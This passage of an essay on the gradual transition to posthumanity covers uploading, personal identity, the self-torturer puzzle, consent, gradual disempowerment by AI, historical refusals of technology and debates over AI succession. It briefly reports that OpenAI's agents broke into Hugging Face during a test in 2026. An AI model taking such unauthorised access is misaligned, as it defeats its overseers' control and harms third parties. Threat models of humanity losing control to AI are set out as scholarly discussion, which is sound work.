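Her objection shows how Dave's case differs from the transition that forecasters describe. Dave's new circuits do exactly what his old neurons did, and hardly anyone would want that unless their neurons were wearing out. People might want an implant that gives them a better memory, a calmer mood or a new sense, but such devices are designed to change how the brain works. The argument from exact copies therefore covers replacement for survival, but not enhancement.

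Chalmers relies on a looser principle for enhancement. If surgeons overhaul someone's mind one component at a time, and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, he thinks it reasonable to say that the person survives. Similarly, we consider a woman of 70 the same person she was at five, even though she has kept few of the opinions she had then.

Derek Parfit, on whose work Chalmers draws heavily, doubted that such questions always have answers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells, making the resulting person less like him and more like Greta Garbo. The patient is clearly Parfit at one end of the range and clearly someone else at the other, but Parfit thought that in the middle there was no fact about whether the patient was him. Once we knew which cells had been replaced and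 which memories remained, we would know everything about the case, and asking whether the patient was still him would only be asking how to describe it.

He also argued that a psychological relation with two parts, connectedness and continuity, matters in survival, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can hold between people who share no memories.

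Suppose a woman's upgrades preserve 97 per cent of these links each year. Any two neighbouring years are very closely connected, so continuity never breaks. But only about 22 per cent of the original links remain after 50 years (0.97⁵⁰), and about 5 per cent after 100, so she becomes less and less connected to her original self. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. If he was right, someone who converts in order to live for a thousand years should ask how much of her would be there to enjoy the later centuries. The same question arises for a thousand years in a healthy biological body, so this isn't specifically an objection to machines.

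Prinz (2013) notes that Chalmers finds some reason for optimism in Parfit's view but doesn't regard it as decisive. Other philosophers are less hopeful about uploading. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, though not everyone answered them all. On uploading, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", and about 27 per cent towards "survival". According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the question described uploading only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", without specifying how quickly. We therefore can't tell from the figures how many would have answered differently if the replacement had been spread over 100 months.

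Philosophers' answers to such questions depend heavily on their theories of personal identity. The 2009 edition of the survey included a question about whether a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt her from new matter. Chalmers reports that among philosophers who took a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent favoured survival and 22 per cent favoured death, while among those who took a biological view, 12 per cent favoured survival and 70 per cent favoured death.

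### A bet on the wrong theory

A person can decide whether to upload without knowing which theory is true. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar adapted Pascal's wager about belief in God to argue that she should decline. If machines can be conscious, uploading gives her extra abilities and perhaps a longer life. If Searle is right and they can't be, uploading kills her. If she declines, she keeps her biological life, which medicine will have greatly improved by the time uploading is possible. As long as there is real doubt about who is right, uploading would risk her life for benefits she could do without.

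Let p be the probability that she survives, U the value of her life if she does, and B the value of the life she would otherwise have. If she simply weighs outcomes by their probability, she should upload when

pU > B.

With p at 0.9, uploading would have to offer a life worth more than 1.11 times the one she has, and with p at 0.5, more than twice as much. These are demanding conditions for someone who is well and content. But unlike Pascal's wager, which had an infinite reward on one side, Agar's has no infinite loss, so a large enough benefit can justify a small chance of survival. If uploading offered a life worth 20 times as much, a 6 per cent chance would be enough. For a dying patient, B is close to zero, so almost any chance is worth taking. Agar's wager is therefore good advice for healthy people but poor advice for those with the most reason to convert.

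Taking small steps changes the bet less than one might expect. Under either theory, a woman who first had 5 per cent of her brain replaced would report that she felt fine. She could learn whether the surgery was safe and whether the device worked, but her estimate of p would have to stay roughly where it started. She could still limit what she risked by choosing which parts to replace, since tissue that dementia has already killed has no experience left to lose.

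### The man who took the money

The question of survival doesn't arise for people who only hand tasks to separate machines, since their brains stay as they were. Consent matters on both routes, but the argument that small steps add up to consent has a flaw that the argument about Dave doesn't. Identity is transitive, so if every premise about Dave is true, he survives. Preferences aren't always transitive, so a person can prefer each step to stopping just before it and still prefer the beginning to the end.

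The philosopher Warren Quinn invented the standard example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Each week he may stay at his current setting or move up by one, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He can never turn the device down.

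In the first week he can have 10,000 dollars for a change he won't notice, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies in every later week. When he reaches setting 1,000, he has 10 million dollars and would give it all back to return to 0. He never acted on impulse, and nobody deceived him. According to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), he can even try out all the settings once a week before going back to his own, so he knows how the higher ones feel.

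A rough model suggests where he goes wrong. Suppose that the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing 20n² dollars. His net gain is then

10,000n − 20n².

He is best off at setting 250, where he is 1.25 million dollars ahead of where he started. By setting 500 he has lost all of that gain, and at 1,000 he is 10 million dollars worse off than at the start. The step from 250 to 251 adds pain equivalent to losing 10,020 dollars, slightly more than he is paid for it, and the last step adds pain equivalent to losing nearly 40,000. He accepts each step because he can't feel the difference and so counts it as zero.

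The model assumes that unfelt differences do real harm. Quinn treated the man's preferences as circular, with no best setting, and concluded that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. When he gets there, he has to refuse the next step even though it will look as attractive as ever. The two accounts differ on the theory of rational choice but lead to much the same advice.

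Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn saying that most of us are like the self-torturer "in one way or another". The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's similar case of a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make to her weight. The exporter who let a chatbot write her letters was in the same position, because no single month's loss of French was large enough to make her stop.

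### How far the comparison holds

| In the puzzle | In a staged transition | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The man can't feel each rise in current | Each step changes a person slightly | Good for fading skills, poor for surgery |
| Each rise earns 10,000 dollars | Each step saves effort, gives pleasure, confers status or restores health | Good, though the rewards may vary |
| He can never turn the device down | People may be unable to undo a step | Good for removed tissue, poor for most software |
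| He can try every setting beforehand | Nobody can try being a posthuman | None |
| He hates where he ends up | People may like what they have become | Unknown |
| One man makes every choice | Different people, perhaps generations apart, make them | Poor |

If people can reverse the steps, most of the puzzle disappears. A man who could turn the current down would do so once the pain outweighed the money. Someone who keeps a device she could easily give up is in effect renewing her consent every day, which is better evidence of what she wants than a form she signed years ago. This favours handover through software over conversion through surgery, as long as people keep the skills they would need to go back. Society might still prevent them from going back.

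People in a staged transition also know less than Quinn's man, who has felt setting 1,000 and still ends up there. A woman considering her first implant can't try being a linked mind or a simulated brain before deciding. She can ask people who went before her, but their answers may not be a good guide.

Quinn's man regrets the outcome, so we can be sure that he made a mistake. But if everyone who converted were glad of it, no one would remain to object. Bernal anticipated this when he wrote that in becoming different we come to want something new. If the change itself leads people to approve of it, it is unclear how much their approval should count.

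Doctors and ethicists already face this question in dementia. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a patient, Margo, who no longer knew his name but seemed to be one of the happiest people he had met. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if a patient like her had signed a document while she was well that refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He thought they should follow it, because the woman who signed it understood her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing that the contented patient had interests too, and that the earlier woman might have misjudged what her future would be like.

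Giving the earlier self a veto seems too strict. A teenager who swears she will never become an accountant has no claim against the accountant she becomes. But letting the later self's approval settle everything seems too lax, because a device might produce that approval directly. A reasonable compromise is to give later approval less weight the more the change has affected the faculties used to judge it. A deaf woman who says she is glad she got a hearing implant is judging with the same faculties she had before. A woman whose implant makes everything seem delightful would be delighted with the implant too, so her approval is evidence only that it works.

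A long transition would also span generations, each of which would start from where its parents had stopped and regard that as normal. A child can't have agreed to changes her grandparents made, and by the time she is old enough to object, she may have no unaltered life to return to. People have always inherited a world they didn't choose, but if the last generation had become something the first would have refused to become, it would be misleading to call the outcome chosen merely because everyone along the way was willing to take one more step.

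### Crossing a line without noticing

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had a similar worry in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He feared that people might lose some essential human quality through biotechnology and pass from human to posthuman history without noticing, because they would have forgotten what that quality was. He was writing mainly about drugs, longer lives and genetic engineering, but the worry applies to implants as well.

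People could fail to notice for two reasons. One is that the line is vague, so that no single step crosses it, just as no single grain makes a heap. That needn't be alarming, since anyone who compares the two ends of the series can still tell them apart. The other is that the change affects people's ability to make the comparison. If people gradually lost the capacity for grief, they might read an old elegy and see the poet's grief only as a condition to be treated. This second possibility is more serious, but it is also easier to guard against, because unaltered people, if any remain, could tell the others what they were missing.

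Failing to notice a change doesn't show that anything valuable has been lost, just as people don't notice the day they stop being children. Fukuyama also has to claim that humans have an essence and that these technologies threaten it. He said this essence combines moral choice, reason and a wide range of emotions, but he was much vaguer about how far any of these could change before the essence was lost.

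David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, asks in *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) whether a posthuman future has to presuppose a human essence for people to leave behind, and offers a way to distinguish humans from posthumans without one. He starts from the idea, in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2011), that our "wide descendants", which include things people make as well as children they have, could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He writes of alteration instead of enhancement because the change might not be an improvement.

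Roden (2018) argues in *Disconnection at the Limit* that a descendant becomes posthuman by becoming an independent agent outside human society. The number of artificial parts doesn't matter. Even a robot counts as human in a wide sense as long as its existence depends on the functions it performs for people. An accountant who had replaced her whole brain with silicon would still be human in this sense if she prepared tax returns and relied on her salary to pay for electricity and repairs. A colony of fairly stupid mining robots that found its own power, built its own spares and pursued its own ends would be posthuman, even if no person had ever replaced a body part with an artificial one.

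Roden's definition differs from one based on capacities, which might count the accountant as posthuman but not the robots. It fits handover better because it depends on the relation between people and machines rather than on what happens inside anyone's head. It also gives people who share Fukuyama's worry something to watch for. Although they can't observe whether a silicon brain has experiences, they can find out whether a system would keep running if people stopped supplying and repairing it.

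Dependence comes in degrees too, so there is no sharp boundary here either. Even machines that relied on people for electricity could make most of the decisions that shaped people's lives, just as many rulers have governed while relying on others for food. A society could therefore hand control to its machines well before any of them became posthuman in Roden's sense.

### What a slow pace secures

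If silicon can't support experience, replacing a brain with silicon gradually won't preserve it. Suppose two clinics turn living brains into identical silicon ones, one over 100 months and the other in a second. Both sets of patients would end up without experience, because whether the finished machine is conscious depends on how it works or what it is made of, and the two machines are the same.

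Gradual replacement might help preserve identity, if being the same person depends on a continuous history. But Chalmers finds it hard to say why a replacement that preserves a person over years would kill them over hours, or why one that preserves them over hours would kill them over seconds. He suggests that instant replacement may therefore be survivable. Someone who is certain that instant replacement is fatal can reverse the argument and conclude that gradual replacement is fatal too. Anyone who thinks only the gradual version is safe has to believe that the intermediate stages help the person survive. Chalmers considers this the best reply open to a pessimist about instant uploading, and it would also be the best reason to choose gradual replacement.

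The fast clinic has an advantage in obtaining consent because its patients have to agree to the whole change at once, while they still have the minds they are about to give up. The slow clinic asks a patient to agree to 100 smaller changes, without ever having to ask whether she wants a silicon brain. She gets 99 chances to stop, which are valuable if she uses them, but she may use none, as Quinn's man used none of his 999.

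Before the first operation, the slow clinic could also ask a patient to write down which abilities and attachments she wasn't willing to lose, and how far she was prepared to go. Every year somebody would read this back to her and ask about the total change since the beginning instead of the next 1 per cent. She might revise her limits, however, and if her memory was failing, she might do so without remembering why she had set them.

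## Why one step leads to the next, and when people have refused

A patient who sets her limits in advance is trying to keep one operation from leading to the next, but the linkage premise implies that such limits usually give way. Four mechanisms could make one step lead to the next: dependence, sunk investment and shared standards, changed preferences, and selection that favors adopters.

### How steps could be linked

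People become dependent when they lose the means of going back. An individual can lose a skill, as the exporter lost her French, and a society can lose a profession. Students who expect software to do all translation by the time they graduate will train for something else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this anticipatory disinvestment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Because the expectation alone can start it, the profession can shrink before the software is good enough to replace it. If translators work for about 35 years and nobody new joins them, nearly 30 per cent will have retired after ten years, and a company that wants to return to human translators will find fewer available, most of them older.

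Railways show the effects of sunk investment and shared standards. In the 1840s, British companies used two widths of track. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's broad gauge did better in official speed trials, but it had only 274 miles of track, while the narrower gauge had about 1,900. Wherever the two met, porters had to move everything from one train to another. The Gauge Act of 1846 made the narrower gauge the standard for most new lines. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the case to show how one decision can steer a whole industry. Something similar could happen if firms' AI systems began to exchange orders in a format that people can't easily read, because a firm with human clerks would then have to pay to convert them.

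But this mechanism can also slow the transition. Roads, keyboards and laws requiring a human signature are investments too, and they make it harder to replace the people they were designed for.

The third mechanism is changed preferences. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) imagines that people can edit their own desires. Permanent bliss sounds unappealing now, but someone having a bad day might adjust her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem less strange to her, so she might adjust her brain a little more. Nobody can do this yet. The nearest evidence is the trial in which relationship-seeking chatbots left people wanting more companionship from AI. Preferences can also move the other way. Jedlička cites the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people who feel pressured often resist.

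If the links raised the chance of taking each of twenty steps from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of completing all twenty would rise from about 36 to 82 per cent. However, these three links mostly lead from handover to more handover. Like the exporter, a company that runs short of translators will want better software rather than implants.

### Selection of those who adopt

The fourth mechanism can work even if most people dislike where it leads. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a time when people run their minds as software and can connect parts of different minds. An uploaded person asks why she should know arithmetic when she can rent an arithmetic module. She then asks the same about language, and finally about decisions in her own life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the pressure to standardise grows. Some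 people prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious.

Bostrom fears that nobody conscious would be there to benefit from the wealth, though he doesn't object to silicon minds as such. In his second scenario the workers are conscious, but constant repetitive work is the most competitive way to live, so friendship, games and humour disappear. He doesn't predict either outcome, but he claims we have no strong reason to rule them out. He considers past progress poor evidence that things will go well, because only the descendants of a successful history could look back on it.

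He distinguishes two ways in which people who decline could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or survive but own an ever smaller share of the world. Suppose they start with 90 per cent of all wealth and grow 3 per cent richer each year, while those who outsource their thinking start with 10 per cent and grow 5 per cent richer. The two groups will own equal amounts after about 114 years, and after 200 the first group will own about 16 per cent. Their share falls even though nobody takes their wealth or changes their minds, and even though they are 29 times as rich after 114 years as when they started.

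It is hard to call that a defeat if they mainly want food, medicine and concerts. It would be a defeat if they wanted a say in how the world is run, or land, since somebody with a larger share could outbid them for it. Bostrom considers even this milder outcome a disaster, because the outsourcers would use up resources that others could have enjoyed.

Sotala illustrates selection with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process many times. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over, and they had shed whatever they didn't need for copying. By Sotala's account, 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220 after 74 generations. (Spiegelman's own paper reported a loss of 83 per cent at that stage, so the smaller figure probably comes from later experiments.)

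Sotala thinks human nature stays roughly as it is because people have separate minds, can't rewrite their desires and can't copy themselves. If technology removes these constraints, in Sotala's view, minds that drop whatever the constraints had made useful will outcompete minds that keep it. The experiment partly supports this, but the RNA could lose its genes and still replicate only because Spiegelman supplied an enzyme to copy it. Outside the dish it would have died out. A mind pared down to a single skill would likewise survive only while something else supplied the other abilities it needed.

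The argument also requires minds that reproduce and compete, which is still entirely hypothetical for uploads. But the argument already applies to firms, and competition between them mostly favours handover.

### Whether motives still explain anything

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a teacher who admits only children who can read at a certain level. Her rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. That has more to do with his lessons. In the same way, selection may explain why every surviving haulage firm plans its routes with software, while each owner's reasons explain why he bought it.

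Motives also affect what selection favours. While people have money to spend, a firm that pleases its customers does better than one that annoys them, so what customers want is part of the environment in which firms compete.

People can resist selection for a long time. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would become a regular sperm donor, yet few do. Human desires formed under older conditions and still guide behaviour now that those conditions have changed, partly because human generations are long. If uploads could copy themselves in days, those with the most competitive desires would outnumber the others much sooner.

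A fair test of the role of human motives is whether the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something else. Their wants matter a great deal if a firm or country can decline a step without being replaced by another that takes it. Otherwise, their wants may affect only who takes the step first and when. The claim that human motives drive the transition depends on the first case, because only then can we conclude that people chose the stages.

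### People and AI as one organism

Natural selection might also act on people and machines together. An evolutionary individual is a unit that selection acts on as a whole, such as a cell or an animal. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could produce a new one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* explains their comparison with the fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. One microbe's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and neither partner can now live without the other.

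They point to AI systems that influence how people choose their partners as a sign that the process may have begun, according to heise online's *Research*. But a dating app that affects which couples have children isn't passed on to those children as mitochondria are. Rainey later clarified that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation in ways that let selection act on the whole, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

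Today's chatbots don't meet that condition, because a company gives the same model to hundreds of millions of people and withdraws it when it has a better one. A family assistant that parents handed down to their children would come closer, if families with some versions had more descendants than families with others. Even then, selection would take several generations to have much effect.

The proposal is still useful because it describes a result other than conversion or handover. A person could keep an unaltered brain and still become part of something she couldn't leave. According to a press release carried by the German science service idw, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, and the outcome will depend less on technology than on how institutions shape the relationship.

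### Gradual disempowerment

Rainey and Hochberg describe people and AI coming to need each other, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that society will stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because none of them could run without human work. We tend to overlook this dependence on human work because we have never seen what happens without it.

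A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone pays her to work. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If machines did the work more cheaply, most people would lose the income that gives others a reason to serve them.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments educated their citizens and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing armies. Even a dictator relies on guards who might refuse to shoot. States that depend on oil revenue tend to pay less attention to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies.

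Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on. This limits the harm they can do, because a creed that kills its followers dies out with them. If AI systems also write stories, hold conversations and pass the results on to other AI systems, a harmful creed could spread without healthy human believers.

People who lose influence in one area might hope to make up for it by using their influence in another. If they lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so they would lose some of their influence over it as well. If they asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials would gain power over what they read and heard. Companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing profits on influencing the law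 and public opinion, and all of this could happen without people or machines plotting it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have little effect on what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In the absolute form, machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

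### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, starts with ownership. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems can't own property, all income will go to human owners. That would concentrate wealth and power among a few people, which is a serious danger but a different one from humanity as a whole losing control.

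The essay also argues that the people at the top could avoid losing power if AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its users wanted. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could ask honest, extremely capable AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and then agree to stop. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

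David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out when a vast new source of wealth appeared. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. These cases are good evidence that ownership is not enough to keep control of a society. They are weaker evidence that owners end up with nothing, since plenty of aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and the people who displaced them were human too.

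Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. It observes that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against her, but that people hardly ever collude in this way. AI systems in China and America probably won't collude either, so checks and balances should survive.

This is reassuring about conspiracies, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition. Haulage firms didn't have to collude for dispatchers to lose their jobs. A lone individual is also safe partly because other people find her useful and live under the same laws. The central question is whether both conditions would continue.

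*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help, as it becomes clearer. That is reasonable if people still have enough influence to act when they become alarmed, and if they want to know about the problem. Yet the essay imagines a world in which most people prefer flattering AI that plays down the danger, and those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people tend to deflect the argument instead of answering it. For instance, they may rely on the state to fix the economy without saying what would keep the state on their side.

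Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario contains almost no opposition. It includes feedback that makes disempowerment worse but little that would slow it, although workers have often fought new machines. Jedlička expects people who live off the AI industry and people it has displaced to form rival political blocs, and expects different results in Europe, China and the United States. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they think a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could prevent it.

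English machine-breakers had mixed results. The Luddites began attacking textile machinery in 1811, and the government sent in troops and hanged many of them. In the Swing Riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, and the courts had 19 people executed and nearly 500 transported to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Labour was cheap, so many farmers had gained little from the machines and weren't eager to risk another riot.

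### Technologies that people have refused

The no-halt premise is easier to believe if one remembers only the technologies that spread. The New Atlantis, in a review of four books on human enhancement, notes that many developments considered historically inevitable in the twentieth century never happened. Four later or ongoing cases show different kinds of refusal.

| Case | Who refused | What they gave up | Whether it lasted |
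|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning babies | Many governments, and nearly all scientists | A rarely wanted way to have a child | Yes, since 1997 |
| Editing embryos to make babies | Most countries with a policy, after one scientist broke ranks | A way for a few couples to avoid passing on disease | Mostly, but under pressure |
| Cars, grid electricity and other devices | Amish churches | Income, convenience and schooling beyond about 14 | Yes, for over a century |
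| Parts of AI training in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks of work and a planned release | Only briefly, in the first cases |

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, after 277 attempts produced one lamb. Many countries soon banned cloning babies. The United Nations called for a ban in a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law against it. In 2018 a Shanghai team reported two healthy cloned monkeys from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. The technique has therefore come closer to working in people, yet nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child. People give up little by refusing, since most infertile couples can use fertility treatment with donated eggs or sperm.

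In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it.

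Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The ban on embryo editing most harms the rare couples who could never produce an unaffected embryo, for example because both partners have cystic fibrosis. Investors see a market beyond these couples. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about 30 million dollars for research on embryo editing and said it would first establish whether the method could be safe. The refusal to edit embryos has lasted despite one defector, but it may not last if the procedure becomes safe and many parents want it.

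Each Amish church district decides which technologies would weaken the community, and often allows limited use of them. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a shared hut outside, and many let members ride in a neighbour's car but not own one. Members lose income and can't pursue some careers as a result.

The Amish population grew about eighty-fold, from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, while the American population grew about four and a half times. By Bostrom's reasoning, the Amish should have been losing out. They have large families, and most of their children join the church. Selection also helps the refusal last, because the young people most attracted to modern life are the most likely to leave. The Amish also benefit from neighbours who don't share their rules, because they can sell them furniture, use their hospitals and rely on a state that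 protects Amish land. A country that lived the same way among hostile rivals would have a much harder time.

The AI companies' refusals in 2026 were narrower. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

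Competitors didn't wait. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

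Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed this problem on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

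### When refusal holds

Someone tempted to break a ban compares what she would gain with what she would lose if others found out. If G is the gain, q the chance of discovery and L the loss that would follow, she has a selfish reason to break it when

G > qL.

For a scientist who wants to be famous for the first cloned or edited child, q is close to 1, because she can't become famous without telling people. He Jiankui himself supplied the main evidence against him. But a company that trains a forbidden AI model can sell the results without revealing how it got them, and G might be many billions of dollars. If the company had an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain to deter it.

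Refusal also lasts longer when those who refuse don't lose their place to those who accept. This can happen when everyone observes the same ban or when, as with the Amish, others protect those who refuse. A company that pauses alone has neither a shared ban nor such protection, so it can pause without losing its place only for as long as its lead lasts.

A clear line also makes it easier to refuse. Starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo is a distinct act, and an inspector can tell whether a clinic has done it. Giving software a little more of one's work is not a distinct act, so people who hand over decisions gradually face the self-torturer's difficulty, in which every possible stopping point looks much like the next. Amish churches avoid this by drawing somewhat arbitrary lines and keeping to them. It also helps that they usually decide about a device before they depend on it.

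By these standards, society could refuse conversion fairly easily. Brain surgery needs a hospital and a licensed surgeon, the operation is a distinct event, and healthy people have had little to gain from it. Handover is much harder to refuse, because the gains are large, the steps are small and software is easy to copy. The no-halt premise is therefore much weaker for implants than for separate machines.

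Bostrom thinks a permanent refusal would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance. It might tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise people who did their own thinking, so they could keep competing. A single country that tried this would fall behind the others. Sotala doubts that any singleton would work. But the bans on cloning have lasted without one, which suggests that Bostrom's condition applies only when refusing puts a country at a disadvantage.

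### Whether to stop the series

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He also thinks people should prepare for succession and welcome it.

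The first reason is weaker than it looks, because most countries refused to clone babies even though nobody spoke for humanity. But AI may make some people a fortune, which cloning would not have done. The last reason seems right over very long periods, though in the short run many brilliant people work for less intelligent employers. Even if all four reasons are correct, they don't show that we should welcome the transition, since people can regard something as inevitable and still want to delay it as long as possible.

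Predicting that something is inevitable can also help bring it about, as Fisher and Severini argued about the race to build human-level AI. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing. The New Atlantis notes that advocates of enhancement often claim that if we don't develop a technology, somebody else will. That belief could set off a similar race.

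Daniel Faggella is concerned more with what should succeed us than with whether anything will. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) discussed with him which traits would make a successor worthy and whether it would matter if AI was sentient. Faggella thinks it would matter very much, because a successor without consciousness would leave nobody to enjoy the future. Bostrom fears the same outcome, which he calls an uninhabited society, and Faggella makes avoiding it a condition for humanity to step aside. But nobody can yet test a machine for consciousness, so we might hand over the future to something that only seemed conscious.

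In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit asks why the idea of AI succeeding humanity appeals to people. Many people who build AI believe that it could replace humanity, and it is uncomfortable to believe this while helping to bring it about. Thinking of AI as humanity's child, or of replacement as progress, relieves the discomfort. He suggests that such ideas spread because they are comforting, whether or not they are true. A comforting belief can still be correct, and opponents of succession may also find comfort in believing that humans are special. But his explanation is a good reason to give less weight to the idea's popularity among people who work on AI.

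In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity can decide not to build its replacement. He would allow very capable AI, but he objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, because he thinks this combination would let them replace people altogether. He proposes that governments measure the computing power used to train and run AI, set hard limits on it, and hold companies strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. People could continue to build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control.

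Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre's limits would be easier to enforce than a rule about software alone. Inspectors could count the chips and chipmakers could build restrictions into them, which would make violations easier to detect and the limits fairly clear. His examples of past restraint, such as limits on nuclear weapons and on the bioengineering of humans, are encouraging, but several countries have built nuclear weapons anyway, and the limits on human bioengineering have never been tested by profits as large as those from AI.

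Aguirre says that what is missing is political will, which he expects to come as people realise what companies are building. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would be better for people to realise this soon, because voters and workers have more bargaining power while governments and companies still need them.

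## Whether the transition would be gradual or abrupt

The speed of the transition matters because people can use their bargaining power only if they notice what is happening while they still have it. Futurists and novelists have long disagreed about how fast it would be. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) describes one tradition in which something replaces humanity suddenly and irrevocably, and another in which people turn into posthumans so subtly that nobody could say when the first one appeared. Part of the disagreement is about the word "gradual", which has at least three meanings.

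### Three meanings of gradual

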